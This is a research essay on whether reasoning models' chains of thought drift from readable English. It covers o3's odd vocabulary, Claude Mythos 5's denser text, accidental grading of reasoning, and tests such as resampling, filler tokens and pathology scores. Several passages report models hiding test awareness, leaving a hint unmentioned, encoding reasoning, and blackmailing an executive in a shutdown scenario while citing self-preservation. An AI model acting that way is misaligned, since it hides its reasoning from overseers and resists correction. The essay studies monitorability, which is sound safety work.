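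Some of o3's vocabulary also appears in its successors. A GPT-5 transcript about improving a program contains the words "Now we also must ensure marinade". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* notes that the passages METR published from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look similar to o3's and include "marinade" and "illusions", perhaps because all three models share a pretrained base. METR chose those passages for its evaluation reports, so they can't show how common the words are. One of the anti-scheming researchers described the reasoning of the newer GPT-5 models as much closer to the English of a chat assistant.

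OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, reports that Apollo Research found 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. In a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, that is about 55 tokens instead of one or two. The rate fell slightly between GPT-5 and the GPT-5.2 version, then rose about 46-fold in GPT-5.3-Codex.

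Apollo reports that the foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones, so a reader who knew the languages could follow them. The foreign words appeared more often when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The measure would not detect a switch into Spanish, and it would count a page of phrases like "vantage illusions" as normal.

### Anthropic: denser reasoning in Claude

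Early in 2026, the user who had compared o3 with its competitors wrote that they would be surprised if Claude ever became as illegible as o3. At the time, newer Claude models seemed no harder to read than older ones.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was generally written in a denser style. Almost completely illegible passages were much rarer and turned up in a few training environments, in very long attempts like those at the card puzzle. The excerpt Anthropic printed shows how bad the text can get, but not how often it gets that bad.

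Mythos 5 usually returned to ordinary language before a tool call or reply, probably because a garbled tool call fails and a garbled reply loses reward, while nothing penalises garbled text a thousand words earlier. The return also means that the model could still write normally. An overseer who read only the last few lines before each action would see normal prose and could miss the unreadable text before it.

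Readable reasoning from Mythos 5 can also leave things out. Anthropic found that the model was often aware of being tested or graded but didn't always put this into words.

Claude's reasoning has also had more direct guidance than R1-Zero's. Anthropic has said that it rewarded the content of the reasoning in models before Claude 4.5, and later models were fine-tuned on reasoning from those earlier ones. While several recent models were being trained, a grader also saw their reasoning by accident in some episodes. The denser text of Mythos 5 therefore developed in a model family that had long been under pressure to reason in readable English.

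There is little evidence on later Claude models. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* quotes Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, a less capable model that was out by July. The card reports that measures of illegible thinking were "up somewhat from earlier models", though the flagged text was generally dense or repetitive, or had an occasional word in the wrong language. This is milder than the scream and the skulls from the card puzzle, but it suggests that the change wasn't confined to the largest model.

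Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July, did better than Mythos 5 on a range of alignment tests. Anthropic's summary of the findings doesn't mention whether the model's reasoning is readable, and the system card, unlike the one for Mythos 5, has no separate section on chain-of-thought monitorability. A model can do well on those tests without readable reasoning, so the results don't show whether the dense style persisted. The same question remains open for the direct successors of Mythos 5, beginning with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September with improved mathematical and scientific reasoning.

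## Is drift from human language the default?

DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have seen reasoning text become stranger or denser under reinforcement learning, but the reasoning of most models people use is still fairly easy to read. In the first half of 2026, three people argued over which outcome is normal, mainly in the comments on 1a3orn's *The unintelligibility is ours*. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the studies of o3's vocabulary, thinks reasoning drifts unless a developer acts to prevent it. 1a3orn and nostalgebraist, the pseudonymous user who asked o3 to explain the phrase about marinade, think whether it drifts depends mostly on how the model already reasons when reinforcement learning begins.

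### What each side claims and concedes

Schoen expects outcome-based training to cause semantic drift, a change in what a model uses words to mean. He also expects length penalties to compress the text, but considers changes of meaning the harder problem. A reader can usually restore a missing "is", but may not notice that a familiar word now refers to something else.

He concludes that when a new model's reasoning reads like the prose of a friendly assistant, people should ask what pressure its developer put on the reasoning before crediting the developer with better training. He thinks developers could probably keep reasoning readable without losing much performance, but he thinks nobody knows how much this would reduce the reasoning's faithfulness.

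Nostalgebraist doubts that the need for correct answers constrains the wording of a model's reasoning very much. On this view, many styles of reasoning work about equally well, so a model that starts with a readable style can keep it. 1a3orn adds that midtraining largely sets the style, and that developers probably repeat the cycle of midtraining and reinforcement learning several times. 1a3orn thinks undirected drift is unlikely, partly because of how pretraining works and how readily networks change, but admits to not having fully argued the point.

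1a3orn had guessed that the published passages from o3 were perhaps the oddest one in a thousand. Another commenter replied that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as in web text, and that "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens in alignment tests. 1a3orn then accepted that "the weird words are very common", but was still reluctant to base a general theory on examples that other people had selected.

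Schoen says that nobody is arguing that models invent a language from nothing. He agrees that the released o3 is unusually degenerate and that its long repetitions probably serve no function. Nostalgebraist accepts that the gibberish in Meta's CWM is some evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce nonsense.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about how much change matters. 1a3orn wouldn't be surprised if a model used "watchers" for whoever grades it, but calls this jargon and says bored nine-year-olds could make up more of a new language in five minutes. Schoen replies that the changes measured in o3 go well beyond that. Which words change also matters for oversight. A model could keep nearly all of ordinary English and still be hard to monitor if its few private terms were for graders, rewards and cheating.

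Nostalgebraist's main evidence is a comparison across developers. The reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, StepFun, MiMo and LongCat models seems much closer to ordinary English than o3's, even in the o3 transcripts from before safety training. Some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. If o3's style were the default, at least one other developer that used a simple recipe and didn't care much about readability should have ended up with it. Schoen answers that outsiders don't know what pressure those developers applied, so their models shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

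### The R1 result that didn't hold up

Schoen had also cited Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), which reported that R1, R1-Zero and Qwen's QwQ often wrote illegible reasoning before answering coherently. (Jose comments online as Jozdien.) This mattered because it seemed to show the problem in models from outside OpenAI.

Nostalgebraist suspected that the illegible reasoning came from how the company hosting R1 for the experiment had set it up. R1 is an open model, so many companies run copies of it. A badly configured copy can lapse into random words in its replies as well as its reasoning. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each, and changed only the host. The average illegibility score, as graded by GPT-4o, fell from 4.3 to 2.3.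 About a fifth of the original attempts had scored 7 or more, while none of the new ones scored above 5.

The new host's copy also got fewer attempts wrong, 29% compared with 40% for the first host's. On the questions where the original reasoning was worst, the error rate was 48% instead of 78%. This suggests that the first host was serving a damaged copy of the model, and that its gibberish had little to do with how DeepSeek trained R1.

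Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that some of his paper's claims lacked good evidence. He thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of that. He also thinks Schoen's argument still holds up pretty well without the paper.

The rerun didn't cover R1-Zero, which had less guidance and is therefore a better test of the default. Jose's original scores were 4.59 for R1-Zero and 4.30 for R1. As nostalgebraist pointed out, anyone who trusts those scores should conclude that DeepSeek's efforts to make R1 readable barely helped. Without them, the only evidence is DeepSeek's own description of R1-Zero as hard to read, which doesn't specify how often.

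### Pressure on Claude's reasoning

Claude was the best-known example of reasoning that had stayed readable. From Claude 4.5 on, Anthropic no longer deliberately rewarded the models' reasoning. Nostalgebraist argued that if heavy reinforcement learning always made unprotected reasoning illegible, these models' reasoning should have been harder to read than that of the older ones. At the time it wasn't, which suggested that starting from the older models' readable reasoning had kept it readable.

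Schoen suspected that Claude's reasoning had always been under some pressure in training. One sign was that it lacked even the mild compression that a length penalty ought to produce, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining". Disclosures in 2026 showed that he was at least partly right. In its April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

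OpenAI found similar errors in its own training and described them in May in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The table lists the known cases from both companies.

| Models | Known pressure on the reasoning text |
|---|---|
| Claude models before 4.5 | Anthropic deliberately rewarded the content of the reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4 | Graders saw the reasoning, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear |
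| Claude Opus 4.6 | A separate error exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Reward code saw the reasoning in about 8% of episodes; the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Reasoning leaked into rewards in at least 2.7% of episodes |
| o3 | Safety training included supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning |
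| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of attempts |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini | Graders saw the reasoning in some training runs |

The figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes from an August risk report, which the brokerage Webull summarised. Anthropic now aims to keep such leaks below 0.1%.

It is unclear how much the leaks affected Claude's style, and Anthropic doesn't know whether the 8% error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. A commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (2026), a post from Redwood Research, argued that the error shouldn't have, because the reward on tasks like these depends on whether the model completed them, not on its reasoning. Someone replied that a language model acting as grader would mark down an attempt whose reasoning included a plan to cheat, even if nobody asked it to.

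In the same post, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that training puts a lot of pressure on Claude's reasoning, but that the accidents aren't the main source of it. Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its replies, and sometimes reasons in the reply itself, so rewarding good replies may also shape its reasoning. If so, a developer could prevent every such accident and still be training its models to reason like a polite assistant.

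Most of this pressure wasn't aimed at readability. Anthropic says the incentive in its older models was to minimise harmful content in the reasoning. This could make a model leave things out without making its sentences clearer. It might improve readability as a side effect, since a grader would probably penalise gibberish, but the disclosures don't establish that it did.

Mythos 5 is harder to reconcile with nostalgebraist's view. It descends from readable models and had some accidental pressure on its reasoning, yet Anthropic reported in June that its reasoning text had become denser and showed the telegraphic style that Schoen had found missing. Descending from readable models evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning will stay as readable. But the reasoning was still mostly in recognisable language, so this is only modest evidence for drift by default.

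### Pressure that made o3 stranger

The history of o3 complicates Schoen's rule. The one intervention known to have acted directly on its reasoning was fine-tuning during safety training, part of a method called deliberative alignment, and this seems to have made the text worse by producing the model's repetitive loops. The result surprised Schoen, who had understood from OpenAI that its safety training didn't much affect legibility.

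Nostalgebraist took this as a reason to doubt that pressure explains why some models' reasoning is readable. If fine-tuning directly on o3's reasoning made it less readable, it isn't obvious that showing Claude's reasoning to a grader in a few per cent of episodes, without telling the grader how to use it, would make Claude's more readable. Schoen replied that these are different kinds of pressure, because supervised fine-tuning gives the model text to imitate, while a reward on the reasoning favours whatever the grader scores highly.

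The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the rule less informative. Knowing that some pressure was applied is no longer enough to predict readable text, because one also has to know the method, the examples and the grader. The earlier version of o3 is then the better evidence for Schoen's view, since its vocabulary changed during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

Schoen suspected that OpenAI had applied pressure to the newer GPT-5 models, whose reasoning is closer to a chat assistant's. The May disclosure confirmed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several of them. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), Redwood Research largely agreed, but warned that the tests could miss a small, specific effect, such as a model learning not to mention a misaligned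 goal that it had rarely mentioned before. Neither analysis examined whether the grading made the text read more like ordinary English.

These errors also show how little outsiders can infer from a developer's stated policy. OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning, and Redwood had praised the company for apparently following it. OpenAI discovered the errors only after building a system to scan its past training runs.

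### Models that learn from one another

A model can also inherit its style from an earlier model, because developers often train new models on the reasoning from an earlier model's successful attempts. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* calls this "direct inertia". It cites experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. In other experiments, the student picked up the teacher's preference for some subject despite filters that targeted that preference. If intentions and preferences can survive filtering, habits of phrasing probably can too.

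Anthropic describes such a chain in a footnote to its April report. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The chain goes back to models that Anthropic had rewarded for keeping harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive that it knows of. Mythos Preview's reasoning could therefore reflect the pressure on those older models, even if none had leaked into its own rewards.

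This weakens both sides' favourite examples. 1a3orn believes that OpenAI started the GPT-5 models from o3's reasoning to save time, which would make the appearance of "marinade" in both GPT-5 and o3 one piece of evidence rather than two. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, though Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones. Another commenter asked why OpenAI wouldn't filter out the strange passages first. Perhaps almost every o3 transcript contained some, or, as 1a3orn guesses, OpenAI filtered lightly because heavy filtering seemed risky.

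In the same way, a run of readable Claude models is closer to one observation than to several. Different companies' models aren't independent either, since R1's base model learned from web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, and CWM learned from R1's solutions. Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If n observations all have correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

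n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nostalgebraist lists nine readable families. If the correlation between them were 0.1, they would be worth five independent cases, and at 0.5 they would be worth fewer than two. Nobody has measured the real correlation.

Inheritance can explain how a style spreads but not how it began. OpenAI's records show that some of o3's vocabulary grew during reinforcement learning, so o3 is stronger evidence in this dispute than its successors, which could have inherited their style.

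### Why a readable model fits both views

Nostalgebraist complained that Schoen's view seemed to rule nothing out. An illegible model would count as evidence of drift, and a legible one would show that its developer had taken countermeasures. Schoen similarly complained that his opponents could attribute each strange model to a new training mistake, but only after seeing it. He doubted that they could have predicted the foreign scripts in GPT-5.3-Codex. The two eventually agreed that the exchange was no longer worth the effort.

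Some invented numbers show why they got stuck. Suppose 80% of developers put some pressure on the reasoning, knowingly or not. If drift is the default, suppose 90% of models under pressure end up readable, but only 20% of the rest do. Then 76% of all models will be readable (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). If instead a good start matters, and most developers provide one, suppose 85% of models will be readable with or without pressure. Seeing a readable model then favours the second view by a factor of only 0.85/0.76, or about 1.1.

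If a model were known to have had no pressure, legible reasoning would favour the absence of drift by a factor of 0.85/0.20, or more than 4, and illegible reasoning would favour drift by a factor of 0.80/0.15, or more than 5. On these assumptions, we would learn less from another hundred transcripts from models with unknown training than from one reliable account of how a single model was trained.

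### An experiment that would separate them

A developer could test the two views by training matched copies of one pretrained model on the same problems with the same length penalty. The copies would differ in only three ways:

- the reasoning they imitate before reinforcement learning, which could be working written by people, readable reasoning from an earlier model, or reasoning with o3's odd vocabulary
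- the weight of the KL penalty, which could be zero or something substantial such as 0.05, with each copy's own starting point as the reference model
- the pressure on the reasoning text, which could be none or a grader that sees it in 8% of episodes

This makes 12 combinations. Separate runs can drift in different directions by chance, so each combination would need at least three runs with different random seeds, or 36 runs in total.

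The most informative runs would start from readable reasoning, with no KL penalty and no pressure. If drift is the default, their word use should move steadily away from human usage during training. If a readable start is enough to prevent drift, they should stay readable, and the runs that started with o3's vocabulary should keep it. One set of runs needs to start from human-written working because reasoning from an earlier model may carry the effects of that model's training pressure. The runs with a KL penalty would show whether the penalty slows drift or only preserves the model's starting style.

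To rule out the spillover that Greenblatt suspects, programs should check the final answers, and no grader should score the style of the replies. The researchers would also have to confirm that the runs meant to be free of pressure were free of it. Redwood suggests changing the reasoning in a random sample of attempts, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the reward changes. It also suggests inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. That would almost always catch a leak affecting 8% of episodes, missing it in about one audit in 4,000, but it would catch a leak affecting 0.01% of episodes in only about one audit in 100.

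Publishing checkpoints, the copies of the model saved throughout training, would let other researchers see when the language changed and whether it was still changing at the end. Word counts can't show how legible a passage is or what particular words refer to, but readers who didn't know which run it came from could judge both.

Small runs might not settle the question. Redwood notes that frontier training may be so large that even a tiny fraction of it involves more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of monitorability. If a small model's reasoning stayed readable, Schoen could reasonably say that the training had been too short. The large developers are best placed to run the experiment, and OpenAI has already done something close to part of it. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to check the effect of the accidental grading, and found no effect on the monitorability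 score. Comparing the same two models could also show whether the grading changed the language of the reasoning.

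## How can artefacts be told from reasoning that matters?

The proposed experiment on matched copies of a model would show when reasoning text changes, but not whether the changed text affects the answer. A row of repeated words could come from an error in running the model, be an artefact of training, or be something the answer depends on.

Reading a step rarely shows whether it matters. Du and colleagues, who found two nearly identical self-checks with very different effects, also measured how well language models can spot the steps that matter. In the main set of solutions they tested, only 1.8% of steps changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than ten percentage points. They trained several models to find these steps and checked the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked highest. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of these picks were right, about the most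 that measurement noise allowed. In solutions that ended in a correct answer, only 8% to 16% were right, although the noise would have allowed 72%. Researchers therefore have to experiment on the text, and it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work.

### Check the server and the grader

Strange text is worth testing only if the model writes it when it is running properly. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist's rerun of Arun Jose's study of DeepSeek-R1, is a good example of how to check this.

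Jose recalled that some companies' copies of R1 reasoned legibly. But those companies said they had quantised the model (stored its weights less precisely to save memory), so he trusted the illegible copies instead. Nostalgebraist suspected that the illegible copies were the unreliable ones. Passages such as "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts" looked like words picked almost at random from the whole vocabulary, whereas o3 keeps returning to the same few odd words.

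The records of Jose's run showed that one company, Targon, had answered every request. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon's copy of R1 was quantised in the same 8-bit format as the copy at Novita, the company used for the rerun, so quantisation alone couldn't explain a difference between them. Nostalgebraist had first tried both companies that still offered R1 through the same service, but the other company's copy often ran out of room before answering.

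| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 2.14 | 0.76 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Only three attempts reached the rerun's highest score of 5. The grader's comments on them mention convoluted chemical names, a notation for molecules that many readers wouldn't know, and repetitive explanations. One would expect these features in answers to a hard chemistry question, and they don't resemble the gibberish in the original data.

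The scores show that the copies differ, but not which one is faulty. DeepSeek no longer hosts R1, so nostalgebraist had no official copy to compare them with and used accuracy instead. On the most illegible questions, Targon's copy was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Targon because it uses questions on which Targon's copy had a bad run, and bad runs tend to produce wrong answers. Novita's copy also did better in the overall results, which don't have this problem, though most of the improvement was from incorrect to partially correct answers.

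Jose found the rerun convincing and said he should have tested each company's copy for capability instead of relying on its label. But he pointed out that illegible reasoning might help a model even if it helps less than legible reasoning would. Nostalgebraist agreed, having meant only that the gibberish didn't help compared with readable reasoning that R1 could have written. The rerun didn't test whether the gibberish was better than stopping as soon as it began. Jose had taken 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found that more legible reasoning went with better answers on some questions and worse answers on others, with very little correlation overall.

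Bad legibility scores can also come from grading errors. Others told Jose that his grader gave bad scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the limits of using language models to detect illegible text and the difficulty of reproducing such text in open models. One researcher who tried to reproduce the R1 results found that different graders gave inconsistent scores. The graders may also have been marking down Chinese words that made sense in context.

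The same researcher gave QwQ complete chains of thought and had it answer from them. Chains with worse legibility scores led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared once the researcher controlled for length. Anyone using a grader should therefore also have it score difficult but well-written chemistry. If that scores badly too, the grader is measuring difficulty.

### Delete it, cut it short or reword it

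If the strange text is still there after these checks, a researcher can change it and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues made this approach standard in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Working mostly with multiple-choice questions, they cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. The answer changed in some cases but not in others.

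Deleting a step is the simplest way to test whether it matters, but the result depends on what happens to the text after it. Suppose a model writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". If someone deletes only the first calculation, the model will still answer 408, because 340 appears again in the last one. If someone deletes everything from the first calculation onwards and lets the model continue, it will probably write the same calculation again. Either way, the step looks useless even if the answer depends on it.

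Truncation avoids the first problem. The researcher stops the model after a given sentence, adds something like "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the answer. Repeating this after every sentence shows when the model can first give its final answer. If it can do so a quarter of the way through, the rest of the reasoning wasn't needed to reach that answer.

But truncation can miss the sentence that changed the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model working out how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first takes a plausible shortcut, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three binary digits (110, not 0110). In its thirteenth sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal, which eventually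 gives 419,430 and then the correct answer.

When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue from different points in its reasoning, its accuracy fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth and rose sharply at the thirteenth. Forcing an immediate answer didn't reveal this jump, because at that point the reasoning included the plan to do the conversion but not its result. Across their examples, forcing an immediate answer gave the most importance to calculations, while letting the model continue gave more to plans and backtracking.

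Paraphrasing tests only whether the answer depends on the exact wording of the reasoning. A second model rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the first model still reaches its answer from the new version, it wasn't relying on a code in its choice of words. The test is informative only if there is other evidence that the text matters, since rewording useless text won't affect the answer either. It also can't find a code that a paraphrase would preserve, such as one based on the order of the facts. And it is unclear how to paraphrase "illusions illusions illusions", because nobody knows what it means.

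### Let the model continue many times

Resampling is more reliable because it uses only text that the model wrote itself. The researcher cuts the reasoning off just before a sentence and has the model continue from there, say, 100 times, then does the same with the sentence included. The difference between the two sets of answers is the effect of that sentence.

Du and colleagues express this as an advantage, the same idea that reinforcement learning uses to assign credit:

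A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is the chance once the model has written a. If 21 of 50 continuations from s reach the answer, and 45 of 50 reach it after a is added, the estimated advantage is 0.9 − 0.42 = 0.48.

Many of the continuations without the sentence will begin with something that means the same, which makes the sentence look less important. Bogdan and colleagues therefore leave out those continuations. If Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ the one that replaces it, and A and A′ the final answers with and without Sᵢ, the importance of Sᵢ is

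importance(Sᵢ) = KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

A separate model that represents sentences as vectors measures the difference in meaning. The KL divergence here compares two distributions over final answers. Unlike the advantage, it counts shifts between wrong answers and doesn't show whether a sentence made the original answer more or less likely.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model and 20 solutions, which averaged 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence means about 14,400 continuations per solution, or about 30 million tokens if a typical continuation is half as long as the full solution. The study used ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On a problem that it always solves, such as 17 × 24, no step would seem to matter.

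In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with part of this problem by resampling repeatedly. When a model writes a removed idea again later, they resample from that point too, and continue until the idea no longer reappears. They define the idea's resilience as the number of rounds this takes. They then compare answers from runs where the idea never came back with answers from runs that contain it.

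They tested this on four reasoning models in a scenario where an AI system that runs a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before blackmailing him, the models sometimes wrote sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" in their reasoning. These sentences were the easiest to remove, taking one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed him (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

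In this experiment, the sentences about survival seem to have had little effect on the model's decision, although they were readable and an overseer would naturally take them as its motive. Macar and colleagues don't regard this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since a model could be influenced by something it doesn't write down. The result for plans is also hard to interpret. In runs where the plan never comes back, the model may have decided against blackmail for some other reason, so the plan's absence may be partly a result of that decision.

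### Unfamiliar text

Deletion, truncation and paraphrasing all leave the model with text it wouldn't have written. If its answers get worse, the unfamiliar text alone may be the cause. For example, a model that has written "illusions" after every abandoned idea for thousands of training steps has hardly ever had to continue without the word.

Macar and colleagues found that unfamiliar text can also have too little effect. They tried to discourage the blackmail by inserting sentences into the model's reasoning. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives, and were either handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model's reasoning in another run. They changed the rate of blackmail very little, and the model often ignored them or quickly wrote over them. The researchers then resampled the model at the same point until it produced a sentence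 with the required meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

Unfamiliarity can therefore make a useless passage look important when someone removes it, and a meaningful one look unimportant when someone inserts it. There are a few ways to check for this:

- Delete an ordinary passage of the same length from the same place. If that does as much harm, the disruption is probably to blame.
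- Compare continuations in which the model happened to write the odd word with those in which it didn't. This involves no editing, but it takes a lot of sampling if the habit is strong. If the model uses the word 99% of the time, a researcher needs about 5,000 continuations to get 50 without it.
- Fine-tune a copy of the model on reasoning without the odd word, so that its absence becomes familiar. If accuracy recovers, the word probably wasn't needed, although the copy may have learned to do the same job in some other way.

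### Text can help without meaning anything

Even a clean result shows only that the answer depends on the text, which may still be a misleading account of how the model got there. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each they picked a chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of this reasoning into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue. The more of it they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The reasoning clearly affected the answer, but an overseer could not have learned about the hint from reading it.

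Reasoning text may also help only because its extra tokens give the network more room to compute, in which case the words themselves don't matter. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a small model can learn to use tokens in this way. They trained a 34-million-parameter model to say whether any three pairs of digits in a list add up to (0, 0), counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, (1, 0), (7, 3) and (2, 7) qualify because they add up to (10, 10). The model was always right when a row of dots separated the list from the answer, but it did poorly without the dots, even with five times as much training.

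The dots probably help because the network can add a different pair of items at each one, then check all the sums at once for a matching third item. This works only when the parts of a problem don't depend on one another. In written reasoning the model can use one result to decide what to calculate next, whereas a dot is the same whatever the network computed there. The model learned to use dots only after training on solutions that listed all the pairs; solutions in which each step depended on the last weren't enough. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

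That is no longer true of the largest models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had been trained to use filler. On small systems of equations, filler raised V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", V3 rose from 54% to 72%. Dots, counting and the alphabet all worked about equally well, but the same numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less. But V3 gained only three points when it had to recall two facts and add them, and a large Qwen model gained a little on one kind of task and nothing on addition.

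Models can also write the filler themselves. When Brauer and colleagues gave examples to Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, and told it not to reason in words, it produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 39%, and counting to 25 raised it to 46%.

Brauer and colleagues examined the network's internal activity at the dots. They could read off intermediate values, such as the two facts in an addition question and, just before the answer, their sum. When V3 got the answer wrong, the facts were usually present but the sum was missing. The researchers then replaced the activity at the dots with activity from a similar problem that had a different intermediate value. This changed V3's answer to the equations 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave the other problem's answer. Their automatic method for recovering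 the intermediate values was right 82% to 94% of the time, so an overseer with access to a model's internals might be able to follow reasoning that the text doesn't contain. However, these tasks have one or two obvious intermediate values, and most reasoning is more complicated.

Replacing the dots in V3's input with the alphabet shows that the dots don't mean anything, even though deleting them would halve its accuracy on the equations. If o3's repeated "illusions" works the same way, another repeated word should do just as well.

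Even text that looks like reasoning can help a model without its content contributing. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before giving the path, most of the models wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, in a form that a program could check. Some learned from correct searches. Others learned from examples that paired each maze with the search for a different maze, followed by the correct path through the original maze. The table shows how often each model found a valid path through new mazes of the kind it was trained on.

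| Training examples | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct search, then path | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Another maze's search, then path | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on shuffled searches never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well as the other models. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, because shuffling some of the searches made the models worse, but shuffling more of them made the models better again.

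They then trained the models with outcome-based reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 56% to 89% for the model that had learned from correct searches of cave-like mazes, but the share of its correct answers that followed a valid search fell from 81% to 43%. The corresponding model for mazes without loops kept its searches about 98% valid, so this decline isn't inevitable. The validity test is strict, because one illegal step makes a whole search invalid.

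These experiments show that text can be useful to a model without being about the problem. They are weaker evidence about models like R1, which learned from a lot of text whose meaning helped predict what came next. A model gains nothing from using the content of irrelevant searches, but it might learn to use the content of relevant working. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, though they warn that its unknown earlier training makes those results harder to interpret.

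### Three scores for a chain of thought

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn several of these tests into scores that are cheap enough to calculate during training. Let p be the probability that the model gives its answer after its original reasoning, and q the probability that it gives the same answer after some change to the reasoning. Each score is based on

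D = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

Necessity is D when the reasoning is removed. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 with the reasoning and 0.2 without it, necessity is 0.88. Substantivity is D when the reasoning is replaced with the same number of tokens of reasoning about an unrelated task. Paraphrasability is −D when another model has rewritten the reasoning in different words.

Liu and colleagues use the scores to look for three problems. In encoded reasoning, the text carries information in a private code. In internalised reasoning, the model's reasoning happens inside the network while the text is about something else. In post-hoc reasoning, the model has already computed the answer before it starts to write. The table gives the scores they expect for each problem.

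| Reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Post-hoc | Near zero | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

To test the scores, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, to have each problem. They used three kinds of puzzle that a similar model could rarely solve without reasoning. For encoded reasoning, they replaced numbers and key terms in the examples with other words from a fixed codebook. For internalised reasoning, they paired each question with reasoning about a different kind of puzzle. For post-hoc reasoning, they put the correct answer in the question.

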